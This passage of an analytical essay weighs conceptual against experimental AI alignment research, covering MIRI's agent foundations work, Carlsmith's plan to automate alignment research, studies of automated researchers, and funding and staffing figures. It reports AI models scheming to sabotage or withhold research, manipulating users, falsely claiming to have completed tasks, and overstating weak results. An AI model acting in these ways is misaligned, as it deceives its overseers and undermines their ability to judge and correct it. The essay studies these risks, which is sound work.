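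Loi and colleagues first complain that people who assume AGI is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it, who should do so, and under what constraints, and ask only how to align it. They also distrust the arithmetic that makes distant catastrophes outweigh everything else. Suppose one policy saves 1,000 lives this year and another lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If the future could hold 10<sup>15</sup> people (again an invented figure), the second policy saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten trillion, it saves a hundred, fewer than the first. Nobody can measure either probability. Loi and colleagues point out that such figures come from polls of experts about events without precedent, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials.

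They think the calculation also leaves out things that are hard to count, such as dignity, justice and rights that people may not trade away for benefits elsewhere. They think it misses indirect routes to disaster too. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate on threats to human survival. They suspect that AI companies like talk of extinction because it doesn't hurt their profits and makes them look responsible.

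AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and reports on data centres and the conditions of workers who help train AI. It also studied language models' safeguards against misinformation during elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. Such findings can lead to a fix within months, while research on superintelligence can't.

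The criticism of the arithmetic is sound where an argument depends on astronomical stakes, as in any use of the formula Δp × S in which S can grow without limit. It is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues cite several times, because a coup carried out with the help of AI, or an AI adviser that flatters a president, would harm people who are alive today. An organisation that refuses to put numbers on the comparison still has to make it when assigning staff to one problem or another. Loi and colleagues also say that long-term risk gets outsized resources, and they cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. Supporting that claim would also require a total for work on accountability.

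Loi and colleagues' position fits poorly with Sutton's and LeCun's. Loi and colleagues want attention on the near term, but they don't think measurement should set the priorities, because they believe unquantified harms are already neglected. Deciding how to weigh a violation of someone's autonomy against a benefit to others is conceptual work. Someone persuaded by them would have as much reason to move researchers out of capability research as out of superintelligence research.

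### MIRI's agent foundations research

MIRI has an unusually long record of conceptual research on AI. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From 2013 its main focus was agent foundations, which tries to work out in general terms what it means for an agent to reason and choose well.

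Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state exactly what problem an intelligent agent is supposed to solve before anyone builds one, as Shannon had done for chess. One of their problems concerns an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player can cooperate or betray the other, and betrayal gives a player a better result whatever the other does. An agent using standard causal reasoning therefore betrays, since it cannot affect the other's choice. But the two copies will make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. They wanted a theory that takes this logical link into account, and they asked what should count as a copy if the other agent does the same thing only 98% of the time.

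Another of their problems, reasoning under logical uncertainty, led to a substantial result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. They may not know the input and have to go and look, or they may know both the input and the program and only need time to work out the result.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

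Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves one theorem after another. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a finite tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from its prices. The trader's strategy must run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

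Suppose the reasoner prices a share of "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every n. A trader can sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten pays $1, so the trader collects 30 cents per share and pays out about 10 cents on average. After a million digits the profit is about $200,000, and it keeps growing. A logical inductor must therefore bring its price to about 10 cents for large n, even for digits far beyond what it can compute.

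For similar reasons, the probabilities implied by the market's prices must be consistent with each other. If shares in "the program outputs 0" sell for 70 cents and shares in "the program outputs 1" sell for 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1. The market can misprice shares this way once, but not infinitely many times.

Before this, researchers had mostly listed properties that good reasoning about mathematics ought to have, because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many of these properties follow from their one criterion, and they found an algorithm that satisfies it. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the criterion as the main contribution. Proof can't show that the criterion is the right one, as was also true of the 2015 conditions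 for a correctable system. Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only that it captures a portion of good reasoning. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computation and has no way to choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

MIRI had started to diversify its research before the paper appeared. *New paper* (July 2016) announced that MIRI would spend about half of its research time on aligning machine learning systems. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a new, engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme, too, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

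MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the organization's new top priority, with the goal of an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Bourgon's main reasons are that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that its kind of work would yield significant results soon enough.

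Someone who favours building first can find much support in this record. MIRI supported agent foundations for about eleven years, and the people who started the programme eventually lost faith in it. Soares and Fallenstein had picked their problems partly because researchers could make progress on them at the time, which LeCun might well compare to looking for lost keys under the street light. The models that unsettled MIRI came from large-scale learning, as Sutton would have expected, not from a theory of agents.

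MIRI draws a different conclusion. Bourgon writes that humanity's understanding of alignment falls vastly short of what it will probably need, and MIRI wants governments to halt development until that changes. On this view, the questions matter as much as before, but researchers have run out of time. The failure of the 2017 programme is also evidence against blaming the conceptual method, since MIRI, by its own account, did no better when it turned to engineering.

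Some people close to MIRI thought it had given up too much. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research on the problems a pause would give people time to solve. A dissenting note in Bourgon's update argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. They may have, but ideas can influence a discussion for years without making any AI system safer.

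Both sides would have predicted much the same outcome, so it is hard to choose between these readings. If some basic concepts take 25 years to mature, as in Soares's example, eleven years of work should leave them unfinished. Eleven years should also produce little that engineers can use if theorists can't make much progress on machines they haven't seen. Logical induction slightly favors the conceptual side, because a small group got from an open problem on the 2014 agenda to a precise criterion, and a proof that an algorithm can meet it, in less than two years.

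## The case for leaving conceptual work to AI systems

MIRI now wants governments to halt AI development, but others hope that AI systems can do the missing research. Bostrom similarly advised leaving the "eternal questions" to more competent successors, but he made an exception for the safety of advanced AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people should try to delegate much of the safety research to AI systems too.

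Carlsmith expects that any AI system able to take control from people could also do expert alignment research, so there would probably be a period when such help exists and people can still use it. A reader objected that a million fast-thinking systems with Stalin's talents might be better at seizing power than at alignment research. He granted that this is possible but doesn't treat it as the main case.

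### Starting with what people can check

The plan responds to the worry that capabilities could rise very quickly once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. If safety research still depended on human researchers, who are few and slow by comparison, they would probably run out of time unless somebody slowed development. Carlsmith therefore sets an intermediate goal of building an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (short for "minimum viable product", a business term), adapting a phrase of the researcher Jan Leike.

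An aligned superintelligence would itself be a system that people could trust with conceptual work, so building such a system can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build a simpler trustworthy system first and have its expert help with the rest. They may be able to build only the simpler system unaided. This reasoning seems sound, but it covers only what people could build. They would still need a way to recognise that they had succeeded, and trusting the wrong system may be worse than trusting none.

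Carlsmith would begin by automating empirical alignment research, such as measuring how often models cheat or tracing the computations inside a neural network. Scientists have a fairly good record of judging experimental work, and proofs offer another way to check research. Companies also have strong reasons to automate similar research in biology and computer science.

The results would then help people decide which systems to trust with conceptual research. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Automated researchers could improve the first by testing ways for people to assess difficult work with AI help, such as splitting it into small pieces or having two AI systems debate it. They could improve the second by inspecting models' internals, looking for hidden aims, and studying whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries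 over to tasks they can't. If the evidence is good enough, the systems would take on the conceptual research.

The plan to leave conceptual work to AI systems can fail in several ways. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to grade new attempts. Companies may not do the tedious work of adapting their models to the task. A model might also be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues power, and could then sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models at the time were scheming. If later models were, he would use them, if at all, only for work that people can check thoroughly, such as experiments and proofs, which leave less room for sabotage than verbal arguments do.

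The move to conceptual work looks more likely to fail. Automated researchers might find that the methods for helping people judge difficult work are of limited use. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could assess a new string theory paper, even if someone broke the job into small tasks and AI systems debated the hard points in front of them. Experts might have the same trouble with superhuman research, although at this stage they only need to judge work at the level of the best humans. Even a trustworthy system might arrive too late or get too little computing power.

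Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build the first trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. If building it does require such advances, and people need AI help to make them, the plan becomes circular unless that help comes from something other than the system they are trying to build. Soares probably wouldn't share Carlsmith's optimism, because he thinks alignment needs new basic concepts that may take decades to mature.

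### Judging work that nobody can test

When developers automate a task, they use evaluation both to train the model and to check whether the training worked. Both are hard in conceptual research because experts disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, even though both men were honest.

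Suppose two experts each judge 95% of experimental papers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of papers. If each judges only 60% of conceptual papers correctly, they will agree on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, and a model trained on one expert's verdicts will learn from labels that are wrong 40% of the time. Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are independent. With 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. But if most of them share a misconception, a model trained on the majority verdict will learn it too.

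When people judge a colleague's argument, they can usually also draw on what they know about her, such as that she is probably trying to get the answer right and not just to please them. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need to judge its work more accurately than hers.

The LessWrong commenter who compared the neurotransmitter figures thought this problem would also affect experimental science, because training on experimental results may not teach an AI system to suspect a hidden assumption. Carlsmith replied that spotting one takes conceptual thought, but that people can often test the assumption once a system has pointed it out.

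The commenter still objected that people can check a flaw that a system reports, but not its verdict that a paper has no flaws. Carlsmith answered that capability research has the same problem, since nobody can confirm that a model asked for better network designs hasn't overlooked one, and that companies will therefore pay to solve it anyway. The two agreed that commercial pressure would push companies to make AI systems good at conceptual thinking. But the commenter's objection still seems to me to hold for safety, because a company that overlooks a design only loses some efficiency, while overlooking a flaw in the argument that a system is safe could be catastrophic.

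Carlsmith sees some reasons for hope about conceptual work in particular. It doesn't have to wait for experiments to run, and he found the models of 2025 already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. This is one person's impression, but as a philosopher he is well able to spot the models' mistakes.

### Automated researchers in 2026

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of roughly the first stage of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which tried to correct ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth).

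Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. Raising a result from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any benchmark failed to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

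For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods of their own. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human one. Thirty automated runs that started from a human idea reached about the same scores as thirty that chose their own direction.

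The contest favored the automated methods, and Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't try out their ideas and revise them. The winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the automated methods had little to beat.

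People had also done the conceptual work in advance. They had defined deception, for example, as a model under pressure stating something it knows to be false, and had chosen the benchmarks for it. That definition leaves out misleading someone with true statements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to work towards when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has made a benchmark for it.

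Delegation would eventually require a weaker system to align a stronger one, and one of their smaller experiments comes closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

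Agents did much worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus a computing budget and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

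The agents did all the engineering without human help, but one of their papers scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. They started in much the same directions as the human authors, but then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

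Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, over dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Their criticism was reasonably good, but the agents couldn't make use of it and mostly responded by adding caveats. By emphasizing evaluation, Carlsmith may therefore understate how much research judgement the systems still need. Newer models might have more of it, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

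Experts in experimental fields aren't perfectly reliable judges either. Kirgis and colleagues mention that NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and that the committees disagreed about whether to accept about a quarter of them. Experts in these fields agree more than philosophers do, but their judgments are still some way from a dependable training signal.

Automated research may also become narrower. Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that AI tools raise individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics studied. Their study covered people who use AI, but Chen and colleagues' automated researchers showed a similar narrowness, with 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy relying on one basic technique. This did not obviously harm their scores. Narrowness would matter more if everybody had been using the wrong concepts, since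 variations on a familiar idea wouldn't reveal that.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Mathematics should suit delegation to AI better than almost any other field, because a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

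OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection, but the overall error rate is still unknown because experts need a long time to read hundreds of papers. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but was concerned about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the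 model had failed to solve.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from certain premises and definitions, but people still have to make sure that these are the ones they meant. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The team found that the Lean code didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the successful check didn't guarantee that the written argument was correct.

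The same gap would appear if AI systems turned alignment questions into theorems, as it did with logical induction and the 2015 conditions for a correctable system. Carlsmith notes that such work is often supposed to contribute by capturing an intuitive idea in formal terms, which a computer can't check. Automated theorem proving could produce many more such results without giving people a quicker way to decide which ones matter.

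People would also have to understand the AI systems' results. According to Infobae, a mathematician wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Little harm follows if nobody understands a theorem in pure mathematics for ten years, but the harm could be greater if a company plans to rely on a result nobody understands when it releases a system next month.

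Some mathematicians who spoke to Scientific American suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do some of what Kirgis and colleagues' agents couldn't, at least in a field where it can test whether an idea leads to a proof.

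### Convincing mistakes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, give the most direct reply to Carlsmith's plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the automated researchers aren't scheming. Under the plan, each generation of AI systems helps people decide whether the next is safe. Nobody can safely test a powerful new system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

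The evidence is especially easy to combine wrongly. Suppose a company initially puts the probability that its new system is scheming at 50%, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one study, it falls only to 33%. The overall assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if every study is correct within its stated limits.

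Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to catch when AI systems make it. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. AI systems can also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Some current errors are cruder. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of test samples.

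Physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Their error did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, since a company could release a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment.

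Their argument also complicates the step from checkable work to conceptual work, because people can't find out whether good performance carries over unless they can recognise it in conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, then seeing whether a method brings the novices closer to the experts' answers. That experiment would be useful, but applying its result to work that no human can judge would still mean extrapolating beyond what was tested.

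This argument doesn't show that people should do all the conceptual work themselves, since human researchers can't test their conceptual conclusions either and have been wrong as a group before. But it is a reason not to treat a large volume of automated research as a substitute for knowing how to assess it.

### AI systems that do philosophy

Some conceptual questions may not have a correct answer for a capable system to find. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Philosophers often start with a concept that people apply confidently to familiar cases and ask how it extends to strange ones. For example, one theory holds that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the right time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified,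 yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge. AI systems will have to extend human concepts similarly whenever they meet situations unlike those in their training.

Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their moral concepts to this case in several ways, and it isn't clear that only one is right. They may still care which one a machine chooses, because they want it to reason as they would on reflection. So he separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would reason, and worries more about whether they will reason that way themselves. People also reason differently from one another, so someone has to decide whose reasoning a system should follow.

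Work in ethics is harder to check than most conceptual work. A forecaster can practise by predicting events a few months away and then checking the results. Moral philosophers can see which views become widely accepted, but a widely accepted view may still be wrong.

Carlsmith thinks people don't need to finish philosophy before building advanced AI, or even to know what finishing it would involve. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He would first build systems that avoid such obvious wrongs, then use them to help with questions that demand a closer match to human values. He suggests that policy on settling space might wait until then, but MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start on it now.

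The question of what counts as manipulation probably can't be left to AI systems. People will talk to advanced AI systems throughout the research they delegate, and those systems may be able to manipulate them. A system could present evidence selectively, or keep returning to an argument that it predicts will wear a particular person down. Some of this is ordinary persuasion among humans, and the line between persuasion and manipulation may be harder to draw when one party understands the other far better. If the systems draw it in the wrong place, people can't safely rely on conclusions they reached with the systems' help, including conclusions about where to draw it.

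### What people would have to settle first

Delegation brings forward the deadlines for some time-sensitive questions, from the arrival of advanced AI to the point at which people start relying on automated researchers. Before then, they would need at least working answers to questions like these:

- Which failures should automated researchers try to correct, and what would count as success? Chen and colleagues' system couldn't begin without this.
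- How much evidence is enough to trust the first automated researchers with conceptual work? People have to make this judgement largely by themselves, because they don't yet have a system that they trust to make it.
- What counts as manipulation, and by whose standards?
- When may people stop checking? Carlsmith treats this as a separate decision from building an expert automated researcher. People could let research run and step in only when they notice a problem, provided that they notice it in time.

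Someone also has to decide how much computing power and staff time the automated safety work will get, which is a matter for the companies more than for philosophers.

This agenda is much smaller than the whole of conceptual research, and delegation lowers the value of human work on the rest. In the earlier invented example, one researcher's work on making AI systems accept correction was worth 100 units because it raised the chance of having a method in time from 30% to 30.1%. Suppose that AI systems have a separate 60% chance of finding the method. The researcher's work then matters only in the 40% of cases where the systems fail, so its value drops to 40 units. She would add 70 units if she instead raised the systems' chance from 60% to 60.1%, perhaps by working out how to assess their research, because that helps in the 70% of cases where the human effort fails.

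But the 60% has to be the chance both that the systems find a correct method and that people can tell it from a convincing mistake. If that chance is only 20%, her direct work on the problem is worth 80 units, and she should return to that work.

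## How research effort is divided today

How much one more researcher can contribute to any of these problems depends partly on how many people already work on it. Nobody keeps a register of conceptual researchers, so the evidence is indirect. People have counted papers, staff, money and, to a lesser extent, computing power, mostly to measure how much AI research effort goes to safety. They have rarely sorted safety research by method, and conceptual work outside safety hardly appears in their figures.

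### Papers

The most detailed count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety (misalignment and other risks from the most advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

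In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the conferences were about safety, or 0.3%. In 2026 it was 999 of 11,979, or 8.3%, not yet counting NeurIPS. The share grew 25-fold in those seven years and has risen every year since 2021. Papers outside safety rose from 2,692 to 10,980 over the same period, an increase of about eight for every additional safety paper.

Most of the 2,328 safety papers report work that researchers can check by experiment. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, and another 783 cover resistance to attacks, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or safeguards. These five topics make up 81% of the total.

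The topics that sound most conceptual have few papers: 27 on agent foundations, 8 on strategy and forecasting, and 2 on AI welfare. Together, these 37 papers make up 1.6% of the safety papers and 0.07% of all the papers.

These 37 papers are a rough stand-in for conceptual research. Some of the agent foundations papers may consist mostly of theorems, which other people can check. The 26 papers on policy and governance probably include some conceptual work, but adding all of them raises the share only to about one in 900. Each paper gets a single topic, so a careful argument about what deception means could be counted under "scheming" or "monitoring", and work on moral questions may have been counted under ethics and fairness.

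The choice of conferences probably matters more than any of these errors. Machine learning reviewers generally expect an experiment or a proof, and much conceptual work contains neither. Bostrom made his case for urgent theoretical work in a book, and Carlsmith published his essays online. Philosophers who write about the moral status of machines have their own journals. The compilers warn that much safety research appears as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which they did not count.

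The conference figures are good evidence that conceptual safety research is a very small part of machine learning, but they don't reliably measure its share of safety research because they leave out work published elsewhere. Suppose that all experimental safety papers appeared at these conferences, but that for every conceptual paper there, another 19 pieces of similar quality came out elsewhere (19 is an invented number). The 37 conceptual papers would then represent 740 pieces of work, and the conceptual share of safety research would be 24% instead of 1.6%. Conceptual safety research would still make up only about 1.3% of all machine learning research.

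The compilers also looked for links between safety papers and a list of specialised safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, and for 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text they could get. Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the specialised organisations, so conference papers have become a worse guide to what those organisations do.

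### Staff and publications at the companies

Much AI research now happens inside companies that don't say how they divide their staff. A Bloomberg columnist whose piece ran in Mint in March 2026 asked four of them for figures and got none. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

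Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including security and protecting users from psychosis as well as alignment. It counted people with vague job titles, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts, but it must have missed people whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but wouldn't supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the real number.

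That objection is reasonable, because a search of job titles would miss an engineer who spends a third of her week on safety. But even if Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, the share would be only about 10%. The 11,000 employees also include lawyers and sales staff. If half of them are researchers, including all 373 safety workers, safety's share of researchers is about 7%.

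None of this shows how many of the 373 do conceptual work. One clue from the column is that Anthropic's 84-page "Constitution" of moral guidelines for its model Claude had a single main author, though others may also have contributed by criticising drafts or supplying ideas. The document addresses some of the questions that MacAskill and Moorhouse want answered early.

A small team can also be enough. The column reports that roughly a dozen people, about 0.3% of DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000, formed the core of its protein-folding project, and the work won a Nobel Prize. Their small share of the staff doesn't mean that DeepMind neglected protein folding.

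Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

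One reader soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched, so at least part of the decline may come from where Anthropic posts its work. Finke agreed that he would need to add the blog. Another reader said that the companies hardly ever publish research that improves their leading language models, whereas DeepMind freely publishes its work in the natural sciences. This makes DeepMind look less concerned with safety than the others, even if it treats its language models the same way.

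Secrecy about capability research can badly distort estimates based on publications. If a company had 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects and published 8 of each, safety would make up half its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Finke thought that successful capability research would become public after about six months, and the reader replied that it rarely does.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the parameter count, training data size and training time for several of their largest models. Because companies withhold such details of their capabilities work, a count of publications probably overstates the share of safety work in language model research, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

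### Money for safety

The clearest funding figures come from philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists 11 funders. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million in grants in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million of the 2025 total.

Some of these numbers come from the funders' own pages, but others are guesses. The total on Longview Philanthropy's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubles that increase to get about $350 million for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes this year. The bulletin estimates the safety portion at $250 million. A few grants appear twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient Giving's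 unpublished grants are missing.

Other estimates for recent years are of the same order of magnitude. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts Western safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year. Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where such money goes. If they gave out $550 million a year, each would direct $9 million to $18 million on average.

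Safety funding could grow further. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of donations to the planned stock market listings of AI companies, which would let shareholders turn their stakes into cash. ChinaTalk predicts that the same listings will push the annual total well beyond $1 billion. Part of the money for safety therefore depends on the commercial success of capability research.

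Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, about 520 times the philanthropic total for safety. The two figures measure different things, because the investment pays for data centres, products and marketing as well as research, and the philanthropic total leaves out what the companies themselves spend on safety. If the 373 people that Glass.ai found cost $1 million a year each (an invented figure), the four companies spent $373 million on them, more than two-thirds of what the philanthropists gave.

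Governments contribute much less than private investors. American public bodies awarded a total of about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants for AI of every kind from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Public money for alignment comes in smaller amounts. The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers grants of up to £1 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

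"AI safety money" also pays for many things besides research, and only some of the research it funds is conceptual. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Some of the money now goes to election campaigns (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

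Much of the research that funders pay for is experimental. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and starred its favourites. One starred area covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and unintentional misalignment.

A few funders name causes that need conceptual work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, as well as on preventing misuse. Longview runs a fund for digital minds. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. If all its 2025 grants had paid for conceptual research, which is very unlikely, they would have made up about 5% of the total. Nobody seems to have broken down the total by method, so the conceptual share is unknown.

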